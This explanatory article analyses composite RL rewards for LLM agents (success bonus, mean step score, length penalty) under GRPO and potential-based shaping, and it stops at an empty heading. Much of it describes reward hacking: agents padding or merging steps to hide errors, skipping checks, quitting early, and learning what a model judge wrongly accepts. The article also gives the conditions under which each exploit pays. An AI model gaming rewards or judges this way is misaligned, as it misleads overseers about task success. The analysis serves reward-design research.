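# Rewards that combine a success bonus, average step scores and a length penalty: how they shape reinforcement-learning agents and how agents game them

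## What a composite trajectory reward is and how it trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a game, a robot simulator or a web browser. The agent works in steps, and a step can be an action, a call to an outside tool or a marked piece of written reasoning. A complete attempt at a task is called a trajectory, or rollout. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. After an attempt, the training code computes a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely.

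In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, and it writes its actions as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model writes a complete turn, such as a search query, the environment returns an observation, and the two alternate until the model gives its final response. The agent then receives a single reward. A composite trajectory reward calculates this number by adding a bonus for finishing the task to the average score of the individual steps, then subtracting a penalty for length.

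### Why success alone is a poor teacher

The simplest reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. On a hard task, almost every early attempt scores 0, which stalls GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that most current agent training uses. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when those rewards are all the same.

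Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tev* how often every attempt in a group fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a group holds G attempts, the whole group fails with probability (1−p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 66% of groups at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. They also describe a group of eight attempts to rebuild a company's sales database from messy files, all of which get zero under a success-only reward. Two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of room for text, and one built the whole database correctly but never submitted it.

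Long tasks make this worse because the agent has to get more steps right, and the probabilities multiply. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of H steps in which the agent picks the right action with probability ε at each step. If the policy doesn't change and each group has K attempts, the first success takes at least ε^(−H)/K groups on average. With ten steps, a 50% chance of the right action at each, and eight attempts per group, that is at least 128 groups, or about a thousand attempts.

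A single success among failed attempts is of limited help because the failures all receive the same negative signal, whether the agent nearly succeeded or acted aimlessly. The reward also doesn't show which step went wrong. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this credit-assignment problem to the sparsity of a reward that arrives only at the end.

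Some researchers doubt that extra reward terms are the right remedy. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome-only reward can suffice if the agent explores enough, and warns that a denser reward may favour partial progress that still leads the attempt in the wrong direction. The arithmetic gives the case for exploration some support, since at a success rate of p = 0.05 a group of 64 attempts fails entirely only about 4% of the time. But a group of 64 needs eight times as many attempts as a group of 8, and at p = 0.01 more than half of such groups would still fail entirely.

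### The formula and what each term is for

The composite reward for one trajectory is

R = B·[success] + w·(mean step score) − λN

Here [success] is 1 if a judge, meaning a rule or model that decides whether the trajectory succeeded, accepts the attempt, and 0 otherwise. B is the success bonus. Each step has a score, w is the weight on the average of those scores, N is the number of steps and λ is the deduction per step. (Some designers count tokens instead of steps.)

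The success bonus makes the reward depend on whether the agent reaches the goal. The average step score is meant to distinguish one failure from another, and one success from another. The length penalty gives the agent a reason to take a short route when a long one would otherwise score as well.

Suppose the task is to export a spreadsheet as a PDF into a folder named Reports. Let B = 1, w = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 per action, and let a useful step score 1 and any other step 0. In one attempt the agent opens the file, opens a wrong menu, opens the export dialog, picks the Reports folder and saves. Four of its five steps were useful:

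R = 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.02 × 5 = 1.30

In another attempt the agent opens the file, opens the export dialog, saves to the default folder and announces that it has finished. Two of four steps were useful and the task is not done:

R = 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.17

Published rewards vary this pattern. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, train agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their reward is a graded trajectory score plus twice the mean step score, with no length penalty. They chose the weight of 2 before training and tried no other. For agents that call software tools, *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a score for matching a reference sequence of calls with a score for the final state of the database, and subtracts a penalty for needlessly long sequences. Hu and colleagues add a quarter of a progress measure to the success reward. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and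 depends only on the final state of the files.

Wan and colleagues average the step scores because a sum grows with the number of steps. In the spreadsheet example, ten extra steps that each scored 1 would add 5 to a summed reward, five times the bonus for doing the task. Averaging keeps the term on a common scale, so an attempt isn't rewarded merely for being longer. Earlier work had run into this problem in practice. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained with step rewards produced nonsensical text or unnecessary reasoning steps, and its remedy includes a change that keeps the total bounded. *Stop Summation* (2025) likewise attributes to summing the tendency of some models to write "thinking" steps instead of solving the problem. An agent can still change its average, though, by choosing which steps to add or leave out.

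### Where verdicts and step scores come from

The success verdict often comes from a rule. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), on another computer-operating agent, uses an executable check that inspects the state of the environment after the attempt. For the spreadsheet task, such a check would look for the right PDF in the Reports folder. Wan and colleagues point out that a rule cannot list every acceptable answer, that it can break when an application changes version, and that its stored answer becomes outdated, as when a company appoints a new chief executive. Their alternative is a model that examines the screenshots and rates the attempt on seven dimensions, including how much of the goal the agent completed and how strong the evidence of failure is. A small regression model turns those ratings into one trajectory score.

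Rules can also score steps, for instance by deducting points when an agent exactly repeats an earlier action. More often, a language model applies a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. The rubric of Wan and colleagues sorts each step into one of nine classes. A step that completes a sub-goal scores +0.15, a routine step on the right path scores 0, a detour scores −0.05, and a wrong action with consequences scores −0.15. With their weight of 2, the step term can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.3.

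*ABSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching the web, starts every step at 1.0, adds or subtracts points, and clips the result to between 0 and 2. In one of its worked examples, a step scores 1.8 for finding a clue and tying it to the right brand, a later step scores 0.2 for abandoning the evidence, and the final answer scores 0 because it is wrong. The useful step keeps its credit even though the attempt failed, whereas a success-only reward would not distinguish it from the bad step.

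The third source is a process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a solution or trajectory. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) credit Hunter Lightman and colleagues with introducing the approach at scale, using human labels for each step of mathematical solutions. Human labels are expensive, so later teams estimated them. They continued the solution from a given step many times and used the share of runs that reached the right answer as that step's label. The survey also cites a finding that these estimated labels are often worse than human ones.

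### One GRPO update, worked through

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training". GRPO is appealing partly because it takes less computation. Older methods train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

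The current policy attempts one task several times, and the training code computes a reward for each attempt. The code then normalizes the rewards within the group (group normalization) by subtracting the group's mean from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group's average. For example, a group could contain the two attempts above and two more failures, one with two useful steps out of ten and one with three out of six. The four rewards are 1.30, 0.17, −0.10 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.544.

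| Attempt | Steps | Mean step score | R | Advantage | Advantage under success-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved to Reports | 5 | 0.8 | 1.30 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| Saved to wrong folder | 4 | 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Mostly aimless | 10 | 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Half on track | 6 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.45 | −0.58 |

The last column follows a general formula in *Explore More, Drift Less*, which gives a lone success among n attempts an advantage of √(n−1) and each failure an advantage of −1/√(n−1). The composite reward hardly changes the success's advantage but spreads out those of the failures, so training discourages the aimless attempt most and the near miss less.

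The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Two brakes limit the change. The update clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference model, usually the one that training started from. (Wan and colleagues leave out the second brake.)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage measures an attempt only against others at the same task, so anything the whole group shares cancels out. If all four attempts took six steps, for example, the length penalty would have no effect on the update. Small differences, however, can be magnified. Suppose the judge had rejected the first attempt too, perhaps because the file was in the wrong format, while its step scores stayed the same. The rewards would be 0.30, 0.17, −0.10 and 0.13. With a reward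 for success alone, the agent would learn nothing from these attempts. Under the composite reward, the advantages are +1.21, +0.31, −1.56 and +0.03. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns a spread of 0.4 into a signal nearly as strong as the one a real success produced, and training now reinforces three failed attempts.

Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage. The update therefore makes the successful agent's visit to the wrong menu more likely, along with its four useful steps, even though that visit scored 0. In the attempt that ended in the wrong folder, the two correct opening moves become less likely. Because step scores enter the calculation only through their average, the algorithm can identify which attempts had better steps, but not which steps were better. The policy can learn this only statistically, over many groups in which bad steps tend to appear in low-scoring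 attempts. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that normalizes the individual step scores and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps. This variant distinguishes between steps, but it again adds up step scores instead of averaging them.

### Shaping, hacking and two kinds of error

Reward shaping means adding terms to the reward for the true goal to guide or speed up learning. If the user only wants the task finished, the step term and the length penalty are both shaping. If the user also cares how long the agent takes, the penalty is partly a measure of the goal itself, and the user may want a policy that gives up a little success for speed. Potential-based shaping is a family of methods that add only the change in some function of the state, which leaves the best policies unchanged under certain conditions.

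Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward from the proxy that training optimizes, and calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is so strict that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and defines hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the base policy is typical human driving, and a policy hacks the reward if it makes total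 commute times longer than they would be with human drivers.

A composite reward can fail in two ways, which need different fixes. The first is that it can rank trajectories wrongly even when every input is correct. Suppose an agent completes the spreadsheet task in 60 steps, half of them useful. Its reward is 1 + 0.25 − 1.20 = 0.05, less than the 0.17 it would get for saving to the wrong folder in four steps. Even a perfect judge would produce the same order, because every step was already scored correctly. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference in this way. Fixing it requires changing the reward's terms or weights.

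In the other case, the formula would rank the attempts correctly, but a judge gives it a wrong input. If the judge marks the wrong-folder attempt as a success because of the announcement that the file is in place, the attempt scores 1.17 instead of 0.17. Changing the weights can't reliably fix this. Recomputing the reward by hand with correct verdicts and step scores shows which case applies. If the worse attempt still scores higher, the formula is at fault.

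Measurement errors are common enough to matter, in rules as well as in models. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on OpenAI's Codex over about a thousand trajectories and found 71 on which it disagreed with the rule. A person who did not know which verdict was which sided with the judge on 48 of them. An agent can also learn to exploit such errors during training. When the same team trained an agent against another model-based judge, CUAJudge, the agent's pass rate rose by 30.1 points over 75 training steps according to the judge, but by only 5.1 according to the rule. The judge's pass rate started 7.4 points below the rule's and ended 17.7 points above it. The rule's own mistakes may account for part of the difference, but such a large change within one run suggests that the agent was learning what the judge would wrongly accept.

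## What the arithmetic of the three terms rewards

An agent can raise a composite reward without doing the task better, even when every verdict and step score is correct. The calculations below show how, and how large λ or B must be to prevent it. They are original except where credited to a named work. Here m is the mean step score, and length is the number of steps. Unless stated otherwise, B = 1, w = 1 and step scores lie between 0 and 1.

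### Padding an attempt with easy steps

Take an attempt of N steps and add one more step with score a. The mean becomes (Nm + a)/(N + 1), so the reward changes by

ΔR = w(a − m)/(N + 1) − λ

An extra step raises the total reward if it scores far enough above the attempt's average to outweigh the length penalty, even if it doesn't help with the task. Re-reading a file might be enough, or writing out one addition as three lines. Adding or splitting steps to raise the reward is called step inflation.

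The formula also gives the length at which padding stops paying. Suppose every padding step scores 1, and let D be the total by which the original scores fall short of 1. Once the attempt has N steps in all, its mean is 1 − D/N, and its reward apart from the success bonus is w(1 − D/N) − λN. This is highest at

N = √(wD/λ)

Let λ = 0.01, and suppose the agent has taken ten steps with a mean score of 0.6, so that D = 4. The best length is then √400 = 20 steps. Ten padding steps raise the mean to 0.8, and the reward, excluding the success bonus, rises from 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent padded the attempt to 40 steps, the reward would be 0.5, the same as at ten.

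The success bonus appears in neither formula, so padding raises the reward of a failed attempt as much as that of a successful one. An attempt whose steps all score 1 has D = 0 and gains nothing from padding. The incentive to pad is therefore largest for an agent that makes many mistakes.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) names the sum and the mean as the typical ways to combine step scores into one reward. With a sum, each padding step adds w − λ, so padding raises the reward without limit whenever w exceeds λ. With a mean, the next padding step adds wD/(N(N + 1)) − λ, where the first part shrinks roughly with the square of the length. If λ is zero, each further step still adds a little. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward for mathematical reasoning that adds 0.6 times the verdict to 0.4 times the share of steps marked correct, with no length penalty.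 Under that reward, a solution with four wrong steps out of 20 gets 0.32 from the step term, and one with four wrong steps out of 40 gets 0.36. The model did inflate its number of steps during training.

The effect of extra steps also depends on where the scoring scale puts zero. Wan and colleagues average the step scores so that length alone adds no reward, but this works only if the extra steps score the same on average as the rest. Their rubric gives a routine step 0, so adding routine steps moves the mean toward zero. For example, a five-step attempt with one wrong action (−0.15), one detour (−0.05) and three routine steps has a mean of −0.04, which their weight of 2 turns into −0.08. Ten more routine steps would raise that to about −0.03. If the attempt's mean were positive, the same ten steps would lower it, acting as a mild length penalty.

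Their design limits the damage in other ways. An action that pointlessly repeats a known result loses 0.05, so the easiest kind of padding lowers the reward. Making a mistake in order to undo it gains nothing either, since the correction earns 0.05 and the mistake loses at least as much. Training also stops every attempt at 15 steps.

A larger λ can make padding unprofitable. In the ten-step example, the first padding step adds 0.4/11 = 0.036 before the penalty, so λ = 0.04 is enough. Padding adds the most when an attempt has a single step that scored 0, because a second step scoring 1 raises the mean by a half. To rule out padding in every attempt, λ must therefore be at least w/2.

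### Merging and dropping steps

An agent can also combine several operations into one step. Suppose an attempt has five steps, one of them wrong, and λ = 0.01. Its mean is 0.8 and its reward apart from the bonus is 0.75. If the agent writes the same work, including the error, as a single step and the judge accepts it, the mean rises to 1 and that reward to 0.99. The agent gains 0.2 from the higher mean and 4λ = 0.04 from the smaller penalty.

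In a longer attempt, the gain depends on which steps the agent merges. Replacing j steps that have a total score S with one step that scores a changes the reward by

ΔR = w(a − S + (j − 1)m)/(N − j + 1) + λ(j − 1)

In the ten-step attempt with a mean of 0.6, merging four correct steps with one wrong one lowers the mean to 0.5, because it removes three correct steps from the count and only one error. Merging the four wrong steps with one correct step raises the mean to 1. The agent therefore gains by combining its errors into a step that looks correct.

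This is step reduction, and averaging makes it attractive. Under a sum, turning the five-step attempt into one step would cut the total score from 4 to 1. Averaging limits the gain from adding steps but can reward merging them. Raising λ doesn't help, since a penalty on each step gives the agent another reason to merge. Rahman and colleagues saw a model collapse its solutions into a single step under a different reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps.

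Counting tokens instead of steps removes the saving of 4λ, because merged text is about as long as before, but it leaves the gain in the mean. A stricter judge can remove that gain by rejecting a step if any part of it is wrong, and the merged attempt would then fall from 0.75 to −0.01. Another option is to define the step boundaries independently of the agent's formatting. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* treats each round of reasoning, action and observation as one step, so an agent can't change the boundaries with formatting alone, though it could still put ten operations into one script.

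By similar arithmetic, leaving out a step with score s adds w(m − s)/(N − 1) + λ to the reward. Suppose the last of ten steps is a check of the result, which a judge rates at 0.5 because it makes no visible progress, and the mean over all ten is 0.9. An agent that skips the check gains 0.044 from the higher mean and 0.01 from the smaller length penalty. Checking therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5.4 percentage points. Whether that threshold is too high depends on the task, but the designer probably didn't set it on purpose.

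### Giving up early

Suppose the agent could stop now and fail, or take k more steps with a probability p of success. If the mean step score would stay the same, going on pays only if

pB > λk

With B = 1 and λ = 0.01, ten more steps are worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. Raising λ to 0.04, the value that stopped the padding, raises that threshold to 40%. A higher threshold can be appropriate, since a user may prefer a quick failure to a long and probably hopeless attempt. The ratio λ/B determines how the reward weighs steps against success. A designer who chooses B = 1 and λ = 0.04 is treating 25 saved steps as equal in value to a finished task.

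The mean step score seldom stays the same, though, because the first steps of a task are often easy (opening the right file, for example) and later ones are harder to get right. If the mean would fall from m to m′, continuing raises the expected reward only if pB > λk + w(m − m′). A fall from 1 to 0.8 adds 0.2 to the right-hand side, so taking ten more steps at λ = 0.04 requires more than a 60% chance of success. The step scores were meant to encourage progress, but here they give the agent a reason to stop before its mean score falls.

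One remedy is to deduct an amount F for failing. This changes the condition to p(B + F) > λk, just as raising the bonus from B to B + F would. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the two changes are equivalent under GRPO, because the resulting rewards differ only by a constant shared by the whole group, which cancels.

A penalty for failure can also make a model reason for too long. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that the model reasoned longer when the reward for a correct answer was lower relative to the reward for a wrong one. The paper explains this as a kind of trained risk aversion. The two rewards determine how confident the model must be before answering has a positive expected value, and a model that isn't confident enough keeps writing.

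Some designers penalize wrong answers only when they are short. The length term in *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) gives a very short wrong answer −1 to discourage "guessing and quitting". The term rises with length up to a cap, where a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one +0.5. Below the cap, lengthening a wrong answer can therefore raise its score by up to a full point. The paper presents this design as removing the incentive to pad, which is true only beyond the cap.

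### When a failure outranks a success

Most users would want any finished task to score higher than any unfinished one. The worst success has the lowest possible step scores and the greatest allowed length, Nmax. The best failure has the highest step scores and stops after one step. Every success outranks every failure only if

B > w(highest − lowest step score) + λ(Nmax − 1)

With B = 1 and w = 1, the condition fails even without a length penalty, because a success whose steps all score 0 would only tie with a failure whose steps all score 1. The penalty can make the failure score higher. At λ = 0.04, a 30-step success with a mean step score of 0.8 gets 1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, while an agent that takes one perfect step and quits gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. Lowering λ to 0.01 would rank the success higher, at 1.5 against 0.99, but the padding would then increase the reward again.

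The spreadsheet reward from the first section (w = 0.5, λ = 0.02) ranks every success above every failure for attempts of up to 25 steps. The reward that Rahman and colleagues tested always does so, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, but their model still padded its solutions. This ranking does not discourage padding among successes or among failures.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer 1 minus a penalty for each token the model writes after settling on its answer. For the larger model, the penalty is 0.0005 per token, so a correct answer followed by the average of about 1,400 such tokens earns about 0.3. With more than 2,000, a correct answer would earn less than a wrong one, and the limit of 8,192 tokens for the whole response leaves room for that.

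*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the task reward by 1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄) instead of subtracting a length penalty. Here ℓ is the response's length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the paper's α of 0.33, a success of average length keeps 0.75 of its reward, and one three times as long keeps 0.50. The factor never reaches zero, so a success always scores higher than a failure worth 0, which a subtracted penalty doesn't guarantee.

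An additive reward can satisfy the ranking condition too, if the designer raises B or shrinks the other two terms. With B = 1, w = 0.02 and λ = 0.01, padding never increases the reward, because λ equals w/2. The right-hand side of the ranking condition is 0.31 for attempts of up to 30 steps, well below the bonus. Ten more steps are worthwhile if the chance of success is at least about 10%.

These settings make the step scores nearly useless for distinguishing one failure from another, which was their purpose. The length penalty now mostly determines how failures rank, because one extra step lowers the reward as much as a drop in mean step score of half its full range. A failed three-step attempt with a mean of 0.2 earns −0.026 and beats a failed five-step attempt with perfect scores, which earns −0.030.

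### What group normalization cancels

Group normalization makes this problem worse. Wan and colleagues note that rescaling a trajectory score only changes its weight relative to the step term. Multiplying B, w and λ all by ten would change nothing. In a group with both successes and failures, only the ratios between the three matter. If every attempt in the group gets the same verdict, B drops out and only the ratio λ/w matters. If the mean step scores are also equal, the size of λ has no effect.

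Suppose eight attempts all succeed, with equal mean step scores and lengths of 10, 11 and so on up to 17 steps. The average length is 13.5 steps and the standard deviation is 2.29. Each reward differs from the group's mean by λ times the attempt's difference from the average length, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 2.29λ. The advantage is the reward's difference from the mean divided by that standard deviation, so λ cancels and the advantages are the same for λ = 0.04 and λ = 0.0004. They are +1.53, +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 for the four shorter attempts, and the negatives of these for the four longer ones.

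(Some code divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation, which makes the extremes ±1.43.)

With λ = 0, the eight rewards are identical and the group gives no training signal, but any positive λ, however small, produces a full-strength signal about length. Training then makes half of the successful attempts less likely. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for their own reward, showing that when nearly all attempts in a group reach the top task reward, some of the longer successes must get a negative advantage, however weak the penalty.

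Chang and colleagues derived the same cancellation, but noted that λ cancels only while its effect is much larger than ε, a small constant that practical code adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This exception is narrow, since with ε = 0.0001, a λ of 0.01 still gives advantages of ±1.52, and a λ of 0.0001 gives ±1.06.

In mixed groups, λ still controls how strongly length affects the advantage. If four of eight attempts succeed and success is unrelated to length, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.5. At λ = 0.01, a difference of seven steps then changes the advantage by 0.14, compared with about 3.1 in the group where every attempt succeeded. This helps explain why Chang and colleagues got different results with two penalty strengths under GRPO. The weaker penalty gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller cut in length.

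It also means that the pressure to be brief changes during training even if λ stays fixed. All eight attempts in a group succeed 0.4% of the time when the agent's success rate is 50%, and 43% of the time when it is 90%.

Groups in which every attempt fails are more worrying. The same arithmetic gives the shortest of eight equally scored failures an advantage of +1.53, and a larger success bonus can't offset this because no attempt receives it. At λ = 0.04, an agent that quits after one perfect step earns 0.96, while one that works for 20 steps with a mean score of 0.7 earns −0.10. On tasks the agent can't yet do, training would reinforce quitting. Li and colleagues give a general formula for additive penalties, in which the length term has a fixed weight in the advantage even when the task reward hardly varies within the group. They also saw these penalties rapidly shorten responses and damage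 performance in training.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two failed attempts of unequal length get advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the weight of the penalty. The paper's formula gives a magnitude of exactly 1 for any difference in length, so its claim that the advantage grows without limit as the two lengths approach each other can't be right. Even in a group of n attempts, no advantage can exceed √(n−1). The advantage per token of difference does grow without limit, so a trivial variation in length can steer the update as strongly as a large one.

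The same loss of scale affects the other terms. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* with two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one attempt in a pair earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both.

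### Ways to restore the penalty's weight

The simplest fix is to leave out the division. The advantages in the all-success example then become ±0.035 at λ = 0.01 and ±0.14 at λ = 0.04, so the designer's choice of λ again affects their size. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task and found no improvement in convergence, so it may have drawbacks elsewhere.

They prefer to normalize each reward separately within the group, add up the weighted results, and normalize once more across the whole batch of tasks. In the all-success group, the success term would then contribute nothing and the length term would contribute ±1.53 times its weight. The weight still has an effect after the final normalization because that step covers other groups as well. Their method still scales small differences in length up to the same size as large ones before it applies the weight.

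Chang and colleagues instead train with an algorithm called DAPO, which discards any group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. This removes the cases where length alone decides the update. But it also loses much of the benefit of a composite reward, because step scores were supposed to help most in all-failure groups.

Success gating applies an added term only to trajectories that succeeded. If only the length penalty is gated, failed trajectories no longer score higher for being short. If continuing leaves the mean step score unchanged, it then raises the expected reward at any nonzero chance of success, as long as B exceeds the penalty for the full length. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) supports gating the length penalty, arguing that a length reward on wrong answers makes short failures and long successes look similarly good.

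However, nothing now limits padding in failed attempts. Their reward is w times the mean step score, and an agent can keep pushing it towards w by adding easy steps. Gating the step scores as well would prevent this, but every failure would then earn 0, and the agent would again learn nothing from a group of attempts that all failed. No setting of the terms avoids both problems, so a designer who wants the agent to learn from failures has to keep the step scores there and limit padding by other means, such as a cap on steps or a rubric that gives filler a low score.

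### From what pays to what an agent learns

This arithmetic doesn't predict what a particular agent will do, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in some attempt in a group. Attempts vary in length from the start, so GRPO can begin favouring shorter or longer ones immediately. Merging a whole solution into one step is more unusual, and an agent might never try it. The size of the gain also matters, relative to the other reward differences in the group. The extra 0.1 in the padding example raises the advantage by about 0.2 when half the attempts succeed, but it could be the largest difference between attempts when they all succeed or all fail.

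Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easier one regardless of how the two are weighted. Writing less is usually easier than solving a harder problem, so the conditions below may understate the risk from the length penalty. In the table, p is the chance of success after k more steps, and m′ is the mean step score after those steps.

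| Term | Exploit | When it pays | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean step score | Add easy steps that score a | w(a − m)/(N + 1) > λ | λ of at least w/2; a cap on steps; low scores for filler |
| Mean step score and λ per step | Merge j steps into one | w × (change in mean) + λ(j − 1) > 0 | Step boundaries the agent can't move; a judge that rejects a step if any part is wrong |
| Mean step score and λ | Drop a useful step that scores s | w(m − s)/(N − 1) + λ > B × (fall in chance of success) | A larger B; fair scores for checking |
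| λ | Quit early | pB < λk + w(m − m′) | A smaller λ relative to B; gating the length penalty on success |
| All three | Prefer a short, clean failure to a long success | B < w(highest − lowest score) + λ(Nmax − 1) | A larger B; gating both added terms, with B above the largest penalty; multiplying instead of subtracting |
| λ under group normalization | Be shorter than other attempts with the same verdict and mean score | Any λ well above ε | Training only on mixed groups; not dividing by the standard deviation; gating, for failures only |

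## What the theorems on reward shaping guarantee

Most of the fixes in the table above remove one exploit but create another, because any term that gives attempts different scores also changes which attempts score highest. Potential-based shaping provably does not change which policies are best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified it in 1999 and proved that no other form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Later work added conditions for tasks that end, as nearly all agent tasks do. The step scores and the length penalty in the composite reward both fail these conditions, and a term that met them would have no effect on GRPO.

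### The theorem and its proof

The theory treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. For a language-model agent, the state includes the transcript so far and the condition of the files or web page. The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes later rewards count for less. The composite reward gives each attempt a single undiscounted number, which corresponds to γ = 1.

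Potential-based shaping uses a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to every state. It might estimate how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the training code adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the theorem for tasks that continue forever with γ below 1. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, and this holds for any bounded Φ, even a misleading one.

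The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory. Over three steps they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the shaping rewards, every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum over T steps telescopes to γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount. The same argument works from any later state. If Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, shaping turns it into Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action doesn't change.

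This also removes the gain from going round in circles, which is how a simulated bicycle once exploited a reward for progress. With γ = 1, if opening a dialog raises the potential by 0.25, closing it lowers the potential by the same amount, so repeating the two actions earns no net shaping reward. This is less obvious with discounting. Bahrpeyma points out that the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward is too strong, since individual steps around it can earn some.

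A whole loop can also earn a net shaping reward temporarily. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential −10 to a state with potential 0 and back again. The first step earns 0 + 10 = 10 and the second, after discounting, earns 0.9 × (−9 − 0) = −8.1, a gain of 1.9. Without the loop, the shaping rewards from the first state onward would have totalled 10. After the loop, the agent is back in that state two steps later, and the remaining shaping rewards are worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The total is 10 either way, so the loop only brings forward reward the agent would have collected anyway.

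### The limits of "no other form"

Summaries of the theorem often drop a qualification from its second half. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, call the potential-based form "necessary and sufficient" for keeping the optimal policy. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, say the same but add in a footnote, "Given no knowledge of the MDP dynamics." The theorem shows only that any added term of another form changes the optimal policies in at least one environment, so such a term may still be harmless in the environment a designer actually has.

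For example, a task might offer a single choice between two buttons that lead to the same final state. The first gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to the second button's reward leaves the first button as the better choice. No potential could produce this bonus, because F depends only on the states before and after the choice, and these are the same for both buttons. But if the second button's original reward were 0.8, the same bonus would make it the better choice.

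Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless in a given environment. A new reward keeps the optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that the expected value of

(new reward) + γΨ(next state)

equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal in s before, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is then the value of each state under the new reward. Good actions must remain equally good and bad ones must remain worse, but how much worse they are can change freely.

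Checking this condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, which is what training is supposed to find out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains networks to predict the task reward and the bonus separately, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action looks best. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of those predictions, and it applies to only one environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and differ arbitrarily in another, at every state and action whose consequences have changed. Shaping with a potential doesn't require knowing the optimal actions, and it stays safe when an application's next version behaves differently.

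### What happens when an attempt ends

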